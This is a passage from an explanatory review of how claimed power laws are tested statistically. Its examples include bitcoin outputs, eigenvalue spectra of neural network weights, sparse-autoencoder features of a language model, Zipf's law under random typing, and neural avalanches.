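The refitting in the third step is essential. The distance for the real data is measured from a curve fitted to those data, so the synthetic distances are comparable only if each synthetic data set is measured from its own fitted curve. Without refitting, the synthetic distances would be too large and bad fits would pass the test. About 2,500 synthetic data sets give a p-value accurate to 0.01.

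Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. As in the network survey, a small sample can pass just because it has too few values to rule out a power law. The average p-value was above 0.1 even for samples of 100 values from a log-normal or an exponential distribution. The five values in the example pass easily, but so would five values from almost any smoothly falling distribution.

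This has misled researchers in practice. Baquero and Menezes (2026), in *Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but not Power-Law Distributed*, studied unspent transaction outputs, the separate amounts of bitcoin available to spend. In an earlier analysis, they had sorted the amounts into nine bins. With 74 binned observations in the tail, the test did not reject a power law for 2025, and alpha was 2.89. They then used exact values for a sample of 1.3 million outputs from June 2025. Alpha was about 1.7, and the test rejected a power law because none of 2,500 synthetic data sets was as far from its fit as the real data were from theirs.

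Many researchers skip this step. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (Corral and González, 2018) reports that many claim to use the procedure when they have only estimated alpha by maximum likelihood. Software may contribute to this. The Python package *powerlaw* (Alstott, Bullmore and Plenz, 2013) makes the fits and comparisons easy but omits the simulation step, which Baquero and Menezes had to write themselves.

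### Step 3: compare the alternatives

Even if a power law passes a goodness-of-fit test, another distribution may fit the data as well or better, so Clauset and colleagues also fit the main alternatives to the same tail.

| Distribution | Proportional to | On logarithmic axes |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $e^{-\lambda x}$ | Bends down sharply |
| Log-normal | $x^{-1} e^{-(\ln x - \mu)^2 / 2s^2}$ | Part of a parabola |
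| Stretched exponential | $x^{\beta - 1} e^{-\lambda x^{\beta}}$ | Bends down gradually if β is small |
| Power law with cutoff | $x^{-\alpha} e^{-\lambda x}$ | Nearly straight until x is about 1/λ, then falls |

They then compute the log-likelihood ratio R, which is the sum of ln p₁(x) − ln p₂(x) over all n values in the data, where p₁ is the power law and p₂ is the alternative. A positive R favours the power law, but R varies from sample to sample, so its sign may be due to chance. To account for this, they divide R by σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the individual differences. If neither distribution is really better, the result follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1.

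For the five values, the best-fitting exponential above 1 has λ = 0.365. The log-likelihoods are −9.94 for the power law and −10.04 for the exponential, so R is 0.10, and the data are only 1.1 times as probable under the power law. Dividing R by σ√n gives 0.09, for a p-value of about 0.93, so the comparison is inconclusive. The bell curve is a poor approximation with so few values, but a better one would not change this conclusion. The power law and the exponential still give very different probabilities for values in the thousands.

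An inconclusive result is useful because it can keep you from picking the wrong distribution. In simulations with power laws and log-normals, Clauset and colleagues often picked wrongly when they used only the sign of R. When they also required a small p-value, they were wrong in only a few cases per thousand, because they left the doubtful ones undecided.

The comparison needs a correction when one distribution contains the other. A power law with cutoff becomes a pure power law when λ is zero, so it can never fit worse, and the test must check whether it fits better by more than chance would allow. Clauset and colleagues use a separate test for this pair. Baquero and Menezes point out that the log-normal and the stretched exponential also contain the power law, as a limiting case, so the usual p-value is unreliable for them too. To measure how large an advantage chance can produce, they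 simulated 99 samples with true power-law tails and independent values. The log-normal's advantage over the power law was at most 3.8 units of log-likelihood. On the real data, it was 3.1 units in their 2012 snapshot and between 9 and 598 in seven later ones. They also fitted each distribution to four fifths of the transactions and scored it on the rest, where a more flexible distribution doesn't automatically score better. The log-normal predicted the unseen values better than the power law in all eight snapshots.

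### What happened to the 24 data sets

Clauset and colleagues applied all three steps to 24 data sets that researchers had suspected of following power laws. Seventeen passed the second step and seven failed. After the third step, they rated the support for each power law.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Good: the power law fits and no alternative is plausible | 1 | Word counts in *Moby Dick* |
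| Moderate: the power law fits, but so do alternatives | 10 | City populations, citations, deaths in wars |
| With cutoff: the version with a cutoff is clearly better | 10 | Solar flares, telephone calls, earthquakes |
| None: probably not a power law | 3 | Wealth of the richest Americans, sizes of web downloads, links in a bacterium's metabolism |

The tests ruled out the exponential in 21 of the 24 cases, so most of these quantities have heavy tails. They ruled out the log-normal only for the web downloads. Even for the words in *Moby Dick*, the comparison with the log-normal gave a p-value of 0.69, which is inconclusive by the paper's standard, so the paper's rating of "good" seems too high.

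Small samples explain some of the passes. Four of the ten "moderate" data sets have fewer than 100 values in the tail, and the one for religious denominations has 39. But some large data sets also passed, such as the telephone data, which has about 100,000 customers in its tail and a p-value of 0.63. A power law with a cutoff fitted that data even better.

### Range and mechanism

Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter argue in a 2012 *Science* article that passing a statistical test is not enough. As a rule of thumb, they want the data to look roughly straight on logarithmic axes over at least two orders of magnitude on both axes. They also want a mechanism that explains why a power law should appear. Without one, they argue, even a statistically sound power law is not evidence of universality. Their best example is the relation between an organism's size and its metabolic rate, which has a theory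 behind it and holds from bacteria to whales.

The range requirement is hard to meet because large values are rare. If alpha is 2.5, only one value in 1,000 above x<sub>min</sub> is more than 100 times x<sub>min</sub>, and if alpha is 3.5, only one in 100,000 is. Showing a steep power law over two orders of magnitude therefore takes a very large sample. Of the eleven data sets that Clauset and colleagues rated "good" or "moderate", only five have a largest value at least 100 times x<sub>min</sub>. For sales of bestselling books, the largest value is only eight times x<sub>min</sub>, and many curves look alike over so short a range.

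Stumpf and Porter were less careful with their evidence. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Rah Power Laws* quotes them as saying that "the overwhelming majority" of reported power laws had failed statistical testing. They cited the paper by Clauset and colleagues, in which 17 of 24 reported power laws passed the goodness-of-fit test. Their statement is defensible only if "failed" includes every power law that did not clearly fit the data better than alternative distributions.

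### Limits of the procedure

No real quantity follows a formula exactly, and chance deviations shrink as the sample grows, so a test on a large enough sample will reject any power law. In Baquero and Menezes's simulations, the typical KS distance was 0.0120 with 2,743 values in the tail and 0.0011 with 313,071. A distance of 0.01 in real data would therefore be consistent with a power law at the smaller sample size, but the same distance would be strong evidence against one at the larger size.

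A large study should therefore report the size of the deviation as well as the p-value. For June 2025, the power law that Baquero and Menezes fitted predicts about nine outputs each larger than the whole supply of bitcoin. A true power law also has the same exponent wherever the tail begins, but when they refitted alpha above a series of fixed thresholds, it was 1.71 above 0.1 bitcoin and 2.16 above 100 bitcoin. These deviations are substantial, so the rejection is not merely a result of having a lot of data.

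The p-value also assumes that the values are independent. In *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, Gerlach and Altmann (2019) generated samples of 100,000 values whose overall distribution was an exact power law, but made each value depend on the one before. The test rejected the power law almost every time. Values became independent only about 407 steps apart, so each sample deviated from the power law by chance about as much as 245 independent values would, which is far more than the test expects from 100,000. They suggest shuffling the data and testing a random subset of about that effective size, here 245 values.

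This correction changed some conclusions about real data but not others. When the magnitudes of earthquakes in Southern California were treated as independent, the test rejected their standard law, which is equivalent to a power law for energy. After the correction, it no longer did. It still rejected a power law for the number of links between parts of the Internet. The correction also makes the test less able to detect departures from a power law, because a subset of a few hundred values can pass simply by being small. The weights in a layer of a neural network are also not independent draws, because training adjusts them together.

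The test may also reject true power laws in independent data. In simulations for *Beyond the Power Law* (2023), a KS test rejected around 40% of samples from true power laws, instead of the expected 5% or 10%. Corral and Deluca (2012), in *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions*, also report that the procedure sometimes rejects simulated data with real power-law tails. Clauset and colleagues showed that the average p-value for power-law data stays above 0.1, but an average does not show how often the test rejects individual samples. Before relying on a rejection, researchers can run the whole procedure on synthetic power-law samples the same size as their data and count how many it rejects.

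Finally, the rule for choosing x<sub>min</sub> selects the part of the data that fits best, which can be tiny. In Baquero and Menezes's 2012 snapshot, the rule put x<sub>min</sub> at 0.47 bitcoin for a sample of about 18,000 outputs, 170 for a sample of a million and 299 for the full set of 2.3 million. More data made the curve in the distribution easier to detect, so the rule raised x<sub>min</sub> until the remaining tail was short enough to look straight. Alpha rose from 1.53 to 2.13 as x<sub>min</sub> increased. In the sample of a million, the fitted tail contained only 0.27% of the outputs, so even passing the test would have given no evidence that the other 99.73% followed a power law.

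Corral and González prefer to look for the widest range that passes. They test a power law between every pair of lower and upper limits and, among the pairs with a p-value above 0.2, keep the one with the largest ratio of upper to lower limit. They find that earthquakes in Southern California follow a power law with no upper limit, while a log-normal describes wildfires and sinkholes better. Their method can also handle data with an upper cutoff, which the original procedure cannot. But it searches many ranges for one that passes, so it has its own bias towards finding a power law. As a check, they suggest narrowing the limits within the chosen range and refitting. If alpha drifts, the power law is probably spurious.

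## Power laws reported in the weights and features of neural networks

The best-known power law reported inside neural networks is in their weights. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) examined trained image and language models layer by layer and found heavy tails in the spectra of nearly all the large ones. Regularization is anything that stops a model from merely memorising its training data. Martin and Mahoney call the pattern heavy-tailed self-regularization because they think training has this effect by itself, without an added penalty.

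### What the eigenvalues measure

The weights of a layer form a matrix W. Martin and Mahoney multiply its transpose by W itself and fit a power law to the eigenvalues of the result. For the toy network with two pixels and two units, this gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^T W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the eigenvalues are 9 and 1. Each eigenvalue is the square of the factor by which the layer stretches its input along one direction. Brightening both pixels together moves the output three times as far as the input, while a shift in brightness from one pixel to the other keeps its length.

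The four representations in that example had the same spectrum, 9 and 1, but only because the two pixels varied independently and each had a variance of 1. In a real network, the inputs to a layer are correlated, so the spectrum of the weights usually differs from that of the activations. Anyone who has the weights can compute their spectrum without data, so the method is useful for models whose training data are secret.

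### What a random matrix would give

Before training, the weights are random numbers, but their eigenvalues are far from equal. Suppose W has N rows and M columns, with N at least as large as M, and its entries are independent with mean zero and variance σ². If Q is the ratio N/M, the eigenvalues of W<sup>T</sup>W/N in a large matrix follow the Marchenko-Pastur law:

$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{Q}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = \sigma^2\left(1 \pm \frac{1}{\sqrt{Q}}\right)^2.$$

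The density is zero outside the two edges, λ<sub>−</sub> and λ<sub>+</sub>. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has a layer with a 9,216 × 4,096 weight matrix, so Q is 2.25 and the edges are 0.11σ² and 2.78σ². The largest eigenvalue of a random matrix of this shape is therefore about 25 times the smallest, so a wide spread of eigenvalues is not by itself a sign of learning.

The Marchenko-Pastur law has a sharp upper edge, so a single eigenvalue well above it is strong evidence of structure. In *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, Martin and Mahoney (2019) retrained LeNet5, a small digit reader from the 1990s, and found that most of the 500 eigenvalues in one layer fit the law, with an edge near 3.5 and a few outliers reaching about 25. In AlexNet they found no clear edge, and the spectrum trailed off into a long tail.

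Martin and Mahoney arrange the eigenvalue spectra of weight matrices in a sequence of "5+1" phases. In the first phase, the spectrum looks random. Then a few eigenvalues leak past its edge, these separate into distinct spikes, the edge blurs, and finally the spectrum develops a heavy tail. In the extra phase, many eigenvalues drop to zero. Martin and Mahoney also moved a small network from the random-looking phase to the heavy-tailed one by changing only the batch size, the number of examples used for each update of the weights. As they reduced it from 500 to 2, accuracy on new images rose. This is good evidence that training affects the shape of the spectrum, whatever formula describes the tail.

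### What the claim of universality covers

The first survey contained 24 layers from image models and 82 from language models, and more than 80% of the exponents were between 2 and 4. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (Martin and Mahoney, 2019) extended the survey to nearly 10,000 matrices from more than 50 networks. In this larger set, 70% to 80% of the exponents were between 2 and 4, and another 10% to 20% were below 2. Martin and Mahoney call this "heavy-tailed mechanistic universality", meaning that power laws fit the spectra and that the exponents fall into universality classes known from random matrix theory.

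Those classes describe matrices with independent, heavy-tailed entries. If the chance of an entry near x falls as x to the power −(1 + μ), with μ below 4, the eigenvalues of an infinitely large matrix have an exponent of 1 + μ/2. But the entries of trained weight matrices do not have heavy tails. Martin and Mahoney use the random matrices as a stand-in, so a trained layer belongs to one of these classes only by analogy. The classes are also broad. *SETOL* (2025), a later version of the theory, gives exponents from 2 to 6 for the middle class after allowing for the finite size of real matrices. By contrast, fluids and magnets have the same β to within about one per cent.

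The claim is also hard to disprove because it covers only "well-trained" networks. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020) reports exponents far above 6 in early GPT and BERT language models, and suggests that those models may have had too many parameters for their data. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives the current interpretation, in which an exponent between 2 and 4 means a network is well regularised, one below 2 suggests overfitting, and one above 4 suggests too little training. If the exponent is used to decide which networks are well trained, no exponent can contradict the claim. Testing the claim therefore requires a separate measure of network quality, such as accuracy on new data.

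*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that an exponent of exactly 2 marks an optimally trained layer in all well-trained networks, regardless of data, architecture and training method. Martin and Mahoney's own figures fit this poorly. The exponents for the image classifier VGG19 are between 2.07 and 2.27, while the final layer of ResNet152, which is more accurate (78.7% against 72.1%), has an exponent of 3.52. However, one layer is not enough to settle the matter.

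### Testing the fits

Martin and Mahoney looked for power laws by eye, then fitted them with the method of Clauset and colleagues. They also compared each fit with an exponential, a stretched exponential, a log-normal and a power law with a cutoff. A pure power law was best in 23 of the 33 fits they list for image models. The version with a cutoff was best in the other 10, all of which were for models in the VGG family.

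Martin and Mahoney check their power laws more than most reports do, but they omit the goodness-of-fit test. They give the KS distance for each layer without simulating how large it would be if the data followed a power law. For example, they list a power law as the best fit for one layer of the image model InceptionV3, although the histogram has two humps and they doubt that the tail is truly heavy.

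Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) carried out the missing step in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, using 2,500 synthetic data sets per layer. Six of their eight layers also appear in Martin and Mahoney's list, and the exponents for all six agree to two decimal places.

| Layer | Alpha in both papers | KS distance (Martin and Mahoney) | p-value (Thamm and colleagues) | Power law |
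|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, first dense | 2.29 | 0.053 | 0.0004 | Rejected |
| AlexNet, second dense | 2.25 | 0.037 | 0.0004 | Rejected |
| AlexNet, third dense | 3.02 | 0.019 | 0.999 | Not rejected |
| VGG19, first dense | 2.27 | 0.025 | 0.0011 | Rejected |
| VGG19, second dense | 2.19 | 0.031 | 0.0007 | Rejected |
| VGG19, third dense | 2.07 | 0.037 | 0.059 | Rejected: a cutoff fits better |

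Of the two smaller networks Thamm and colleagues tested, one passed and one failed, so six of the eight power laws failed in all. They also estimated the exponent, alpha, at different points along the tail. In the last VGG19 layer, alpha rose from about 2 in the middle of the tail to about 3 among the largest eigenvalues. They conclude that the spectra have heavy tails but generally do not follow a single power law, and that the fitted exponent is a heuristic for describing spectra.

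Eight layers are a small sample compared with 10,000, and none came from a language model. In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) studied 360 Transformers (the standard architecture for language models) trained for translation, along with 51 published models. They fitted a power law, a power law with a cutoff and an exponential to each spectrum, and found it hard to predict which would fit best. Some spectra had no straight section on logarithmic axes. The power law with a cutoff worked better on poorly trained models.

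### Eigenvalues repel each other

The eigenvalues of a matrix also break the p-value's assumption of independence. The two eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix with a and c on the diagonal and b off it differ by

$$\sqrt{(a - c)^2 + 4b^2}.$$

The two eigenvalues are equal only if a equals c and b is zero. A near-tie requires both conditions to nearly hold at once, so near-ties are rare, an effect physicists call eigenvalue repulsion. In a large random matrix, the chance that two neighbouring eigenvalues lie closer than a tenth of the average spacing is about 0.8%, compared with 9.5% for independent values.

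This also makes the values unusually evenly spaced across the whole spectrum. In a stretch that should contain ten values, independent draws would give 10 ± 3.2, while the eigenvalues of a random matrix give about 10 ± 1. Thamm and colleagues found that trained networks keep this regularity, with spacings that matched the random-matrix prediction in every layer they examined.

The earthquakes Gerlach and Altmann studied depended on one another in a way that made the usual test too strict. Repulsion between eigenvalues should make it too lenient, because values that repel each other follow their own distribution more closely than independent draws do. The synthetic samples are drawn independently, so they stray too far from their fits and make the real data's fit look better than it is. The p-value of 0.999 for AlexNet's third layer may be an example, since independent draws would fit that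 closely only about once in a thousand times. If the eigenvalues in the tail repel each other like the rest, the rejections in the table are more reliable than they appear, and the one pass is less reliable.

A better test would simulate whole matrices instead of separate eigenvalues. A researcher could build random matrices of the same shape whose underlying variances follow the fitted power law, compute their eigenvalues, and refit each set. The distance between each set and its fit could then be compared with the distance for the real matrix. Shuffling the entries of W keeps the individual weights but destroys their arrangement, so it can show that the arrangement matters but not that the tail is a power law. Training the network again from several random starts would show how much the exponent varies when nothing else changes.

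### The exponent and test accuracy

Practical interest in the theory comes mostly from its use in predicting which models will do well on new data. Martin and Mahoney combine the exponents of all L layers into one number,

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l} \alpha_l \log_{10} \lambda_l^{\max},$$

where the last factor is the logarithm of the layer's largest eigenvalue. Lower values should mean better models. Across eight versions of VGG, accuracy rises from 69.0% to 74.3% as this number falls from 1.84 to 0.81, with only one pair out of order. Four of the eight are copies of the other four with an added normalisation step, and each copy has a lower value and higher accuracy than its original, so depth alone does not explain the trend.

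However, the measure mixes the shape of the tail with the size of the weights. Several ResNet models have negative values, as low as −1.74, because many of their largest eigenvalues are below 1 and so have negative logarithms. In such a layer, a larger exponent lowers the score, contrary to the theory. A simpler measure, the average logarithm of the matrix's overall size, uses no power law and does nearly as well. On the ResNets, Martin and Mahoney describe their own measure as only as good as this simpler one or slightly better.

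They then tried eleven more families of image models and counted eight successes and three failures. In one of the failures, FDMobileNet, accuracy rises from 44% to 65% while the score gets worse, from 6.4 to 7.1. The eight successes are also weaker evidence than they sound. Four of those families have only two models, so chance alone would order each correctly half the time. One of the four, SqueezeNet, is in the wrong order, since the slightly more accurate model has the higher score.

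Yang and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They compared 28 measures on language models and found that those based on the shape of the spectrum predicted test performance better than those based on the size of the weights, so the shape does seem to carry information about quality. But they could not say which family of curves describes the spectra, so the shape can predict performance even if the spectra do not follow a power law. *HTMuon* (2026) builds on the link between heavier tails and better models to motivate a new method for updating weights during training.

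### Explanations for the tail

Any explanation has to produce heavy tails in the eigenvalues but not in the individual weights. Random noise during training can give the weights themselves heavy tails, but *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) left the step from weights to spectra for future work. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) argues that the tail is a symptom of localisation, in which an eigenvector concentrates on a few units. Thamm and colleagues found such concentration in the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Another popular idea is that the weights inherit the tail from the data.

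Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) propose in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* that structure in the network weakens the repulsion between eigenvalues. In their model, the probability of a set of N eigenvalues includes a factor for each pair, equal to the gap between them raised to the power κ/N. A large κ gives the Marchenko-Pastur law, and a small one gives a heavy tail. For weight matrices, the model predicts a power law with an exponential cutoff. Mahoney's later theory is thus consistent with the conclusion of Thamm and colleagues that a pure power law is the wrong form.

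Taken literally, however, the model gets the spacings between eigenvalues wrong. Hodgkinson and colleagues match the heavy-tailed spectra of a small network with a κ of 5.5 or less, so with a few hundred eigenvalues the power is below 0.03 and neighbours should barely repel. In an ordinary random matrix the power is 1, and Thamm and colleagues measured between 0.79 and 1.04 in trained layers. The formula may still describe the tail correctly, since Hodgkinson and colleagues offer it as an approximation to the overall density.

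### A power law in the features of a language model

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, report a power law in features rather than weights. They studied sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model from Google. A dictionary with about 16,000 entries gives a cloud of as many points in activation space. They computed the variances of this cloud along its principal directions, kept the 100 largest, and fitted a straight line to them on logarithmic axes.

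The slope was −0.47 at layer 12, in the middle of the model, compared with −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. Li and colleagues describe the cloud as a "fractal cucumber" whose width falls off as a power law from one dimension to the next.

With a slope of −0.47, the hundredth eigenvalue is smaller than the first by a factor of

$$100^{0.47} \approx 8.7.$$

The ranks cover two orders of magnitude, but the eigenvalues cover less than one. They fall by a factor of only about 3.0 at layer 0 and 3.2 at layer 24. Stumpf and Porter's rule of thumb requires two orders of magnitude on both axes. At a slope of −0.47, that would take about 18,000 ranks, but the activation space of Gemma-2-2b has only 2,304 dimensions, so no layer with a slope that shallow could meet the rule, however well the line fitted.

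This slope is also not the exponent that Martin and Mahoney report. If the nth largest eigenvalue is proportional to n<sup>−s</sup>, then the number of eigenvalues above λ is proportional to λ<sup>−1/s</sup>. The density is the rate at which that number falls, so its exponent is

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{1}{s}.$$

For s = 0.47 this gives an alpha of about 3.1, and for the early and late layers about 5. A shallow line on a rank plot therefore corresponds to a steep distribution, in which very large values are rare.

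### Ruling out a round cloud

Li and colleagues compared the spectrum with that of an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same variance in every direction. For such a cloud of 16,384 points in 2,304 dimensions, the ratio Q of points to dimensions is 7.1, and the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts that the hundredth eigenvalue should be only about 10% below the first. At layer 12, the measured hundredth eigenvalue is 89% below the first, so the cloud is certainly not round. The cloud is also clearly more elongated at layer 12 than at either end of the model, and that comparison does not depend on the form of the curve.

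But an elongated cloud need not follow a power law. If the 2,304 variances instead followed a log-normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in their natural logarithms, the largest eigenvalues, as fractions of the first, would be almost the same as under the power law.

| Rank | Power law, slope −0.47 | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
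| 30 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The two columns never differ by more than about 6%, so a straight line would fit either of them well. The early and late layers may not even have a heavy tail, since an exponential distribution would fall by a factor of about 2.7 over the same ranks, close to the observed 3.

Li and colleagues did not fit the spectrum with a log-normal, an exponential or any other alternative to a power law. Doing so would be an easy improvement, especially if each curve were tested on eigenvalues outside the range used to fit it. They left out the smallest eigenvalues because the spectrum drops abruptly there, which they attribute to limited data. But many eigenvalues lie between the hundredth and that drop, and a power law should continue through them.

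### Lobes and crystals

Li and colleagues also looked for structure at two smaller scales. At the middle scale, they asked whether features that tend to be active in the same passages also lie near each other. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, recorded which features were active in each block of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and grouped the features by how often they were active in the same block. When they split the features into two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. They call these groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain.

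Li and colleagues found in two tests that the lobes occupy different regions. In the first, they grouped the features again by direction alone, and the two groupings agreed 954 standard deviations more than the average for shuffled labels. In the second, they trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its position, and it did 74 standard deviations better than with random directions.

Such figures rule out chance, but with 16,384 features even a weak link would be many standard deviations from the baseline. The random baselines also don't rule out an ordinary explanation. If activations on code lie in a different region from activations on prose, the features that reconstruct them will tend to point to different regions too. Shuffling labels or using random directions removes this effect. To show that lobes reflect more than this effect, a researcher would need a baseline that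 preserves it, such as an SAE trained on artificial activations with two broad topics and no other structure.

At the smallest scale, Li and colleagues searched SAE features for "crystals", sets of four concepts that form a parallelogram, as when the step from "man" to "woman" matches the step from "king" to "queen". They found mostly noise. They then examined the model's own activations at an early layer and found that word length was distorting the parallelograms. For example, "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern".

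They removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate known groups, here word pairs that share a relation. The parallelograms became much clearer. But the method is designed to tighten these groups, so the improvement needs checking on word pairs that were not used to fit it, or against the same procedure with the relations shuffled.

All three results come from one model, and Li and colleagues do not claim that the results hold for every network. They write that they have not explained why the structure forms, and they call for work on that question.

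## Different processes that produce the same pattern

Very different processes can produce the same pattern, so a pattern can pass every statistical test while its cause remains unknown. The standard example is Zipf's law. If you rank the words of a long text by how often they occur, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank, so the tenth most common word is about a tenth as frequent as the most common. Many researchers looked for a deep explanation, such as a balance between the speaker's effort and the listener's.

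### Random typing

Miller (1957), in *Some Effects of Intermittent Silence*, showed that the law needs no such explanation. He imagined a monkey that hits the keys of a typewriter at random but never hits the space bar twice in a row. Suppose there are 26 letters and a space, and that all the keys the monkey may hit are equally likely. The first letter of a word then has a probability of 1/26, and each later keystroke, including the space that ends the word, has a probability of 1/27. The probability of any particular word of i letters is

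$$\frac{1}{26} \cdot \left(\frac{1}{27}\right)^{i-1} \cdot \frac{1}{27} = \frac{1}{26 \cdot 27^{\,i}}.$$

Each extra letter makes a word 27 times rarer, but it also multiplies the number of possible words by 26. One-letter words take ranks 1 to 26, two-letter words take ranks 27 to 702, and so on.

| Letters | Possible words | Middle rank | Probability of each word | Rank × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
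| 1 | 26 | 13.5 | 1/702 | 0.0192 |
| 2 | 676 | 364.5 | 1/18,954 | 0.0192 |
| 3 | 17,576 | 9,490.5 | 1/511,758 | 0.0185 |
| 4 | 456,976 | 246,766.5 | 1/13,817,466 | 0.0179 |

If Zipf's law held exactly, the last column would be constant. It falls by only 7% while the rank rises more than 18,000-fold. To get the exponent, note that the rank r grows in proportion to 26<sup>i</sup>, so i is log r / log 26 plus a constant. The probability falls as 27<sup>−i</sup>, and therefore

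$$p(r) \propto 27^{-\log r / \log 26} = r^{-\log 27 / \log 26}, \qquad \frac{\log 27}{\log 26} \approx 1.01.$$

Miller gave the space bar a probability of 0.18, as in English. The exponent is then 1.06, and a word's rank times its probability is about 0.11. Zipf had found about 0.10 in most natural languages, so the monkey's text matches the height of the curve as well as its slope. According to *The Random Division of the Unit Interval and the Approximate -1 Exponent* (2015), the exponent still approaches 1 for large alphabets when some letters are more common than others, as in real languages.

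Miller points out that Benoit Mandelbrot had already derived the same equation by minimising the average cost of conveying information, and that Herbert Simon had explained Zipf's law with a random growth process. An efficient code, a growth process and a monkey typing at random all produce much the same curve, so we cannot tell from the curve alone which process produced it. In *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models*, Berman (2025) suggests using random typing as a null model. He argues that any language model trained on real text will produce words with Zipf-like frequencies, and that this is not a sign that it understands language.

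### Where random typing fails

Random typing shows that Zipf's law can arise without language, but not that it arises this way in real texts. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* lists two differences between random typing and real texts. The lengths of real words do not follow the exponential distribution that random typing produces. Real words of the same length, such as "the" and "emu", also have very different frequencies, while random typing would produce them equally often.

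Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010), in *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, compared ten English texts with random texts of the same length, using the number of different words and the mean and standard deviation of the word ranks. The random texts did not match the real ones, even when they used the real text's letter frequencies.

Vocabulary size shows how large the mismatch is. The version of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* used in the comparison has 27,342 words, of which 2,574 are different. The formulas for random typing predict that a monkey with the same 28 characters and the same rate of spaces would produce about 15,700 different words. It would type each of the 784 possible two-letter words six or seven times on average, but it would never type most of the nearly 22,000 possible three-letter words. Almost every longer word it typed would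 appear only once.

Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg suggest that Zipf's law might be a fundamental law of language. Their tests are good evidence against random typing as the explanation but do not cover Simon's growth process or any other mechanism, so the suggestion goes well beyond the result.

### Other routes to a power law

Random typing produces a power law by combining two exponentials, and so does growth that stops at random times. Suppose colonies of bacteria double every hour, and that half of the colonies still growing stop each hour. Half of them reach size 2, a quarter reach size 4 and an eighth reach size 8, so the share that reaches size x is 1/x. More generally, if the growth rate is g and colonies stop at rate λ, the distribution of sizes has the exponent

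$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{\lambda}{g}.$$

Here the two rates are equal and alpha is 2. Other rates can give any exponent above 1, so a good fit to one exponent is weak evidence that this process produced the pattern.

*Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables* (Aitchison, Corradi and Latham, 2016) describes a more general way to produce Zipf's law, using a hidden variable. This is an unrecorded property that affects the data, such as a word's part of speech. Suppose a language has 10 very common words, 100 less common ones and 1,000 rare ones, and each group makes up a third of every text. If the words within a group are equally frequent, their frequencies are 1/30, 1/300 and 1/3,000, and the groups end at ranks 10, 110 and 1,110. The whole vocabulary roughly follows Zipf's law in three large steps, although no group follows it alone. Random typing is a special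 case in which the hidden variable is word length.

The same difficulty arises in neuroscience, where some researchers took power laws in neural activity as evidence that the brain operates at a critical point. Neurons often fire in bursts, called avalanches, separated by silence. In cultured neurons, the sizes and durations of avalanches appeared to follow power laws with exponents of 1.7 and 1.9, compared with 1.5 and 2 in the theory of critical points. In *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, Touboul and Destexhe (2015) simulated a standard network of spiking neurons at settings away from any transition. The exponents were 1.42 for size and 2.11 for duration, and both power laws passed a goodness-of-fit test with p-values of about 0.99. The same power laws appeared with independent random units in place of the neurons.

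One measurement did separate the simulation from a critical system. At a critical point, the average size of an avalanche should grow as a power of its duration, and the other two exponents determine that power:

$$\gamma = \frac{\alpha_{\text{duration}} - 1}{\alpha_{\text{size}} - 1} = \frac{1.11}{0.42} \approx 2.64.$$

The simulation gave 1.50. But even when this relation holds, it is not decisive evidence for a critical point. Destexhe and Touboul (2021), in *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, found two non-critical systems that passed every test in a recent paper supporting the critical-brain hypothesis. *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis*, which defends the hypothesis, describes the criticism that even unconnected neurons driven by something like coin flips can show many signatures of criticality.

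### Equal degrees, opposite designs

Two systems can show exactly the same pattern and still work in opposite ways. *A First-Principles Approach to Understanding the Internet's Router-level Topology* (Li, Alderson and colleagues, 2004) compares five small networks with the same power-law degree distribution. Their nodes represent routers, the machines that pass data across the Internet. A router can process only a limited amount of traffic, so it can have a few fast connections or many slow ones. One top model from 2002, for instance, could run up to 15 connections at 10 gigabits per second each, or up to 120 slower ones.

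They calculated the maximum traffic each network could carry with the same routers. They also multiplied the degrees at the two ends of each link, added up these products over all links, and rescaled the sum to run from 0 to 1. The result is high when hubs connect to other hubs. They call it relative likelihood because random wiring tends to produce networks with high values.

| Network | Maximum traffic (gigabits per second) | Relative likelihood |
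|---|---|---|
| Engineered, with hubs near the edge | 1,130 | 0.05 |
| Modelled on Abilene, a US university network | 395 | 0.03 |
| Poor design, with a chain of routers as its core | 18.6 | 0.07 |
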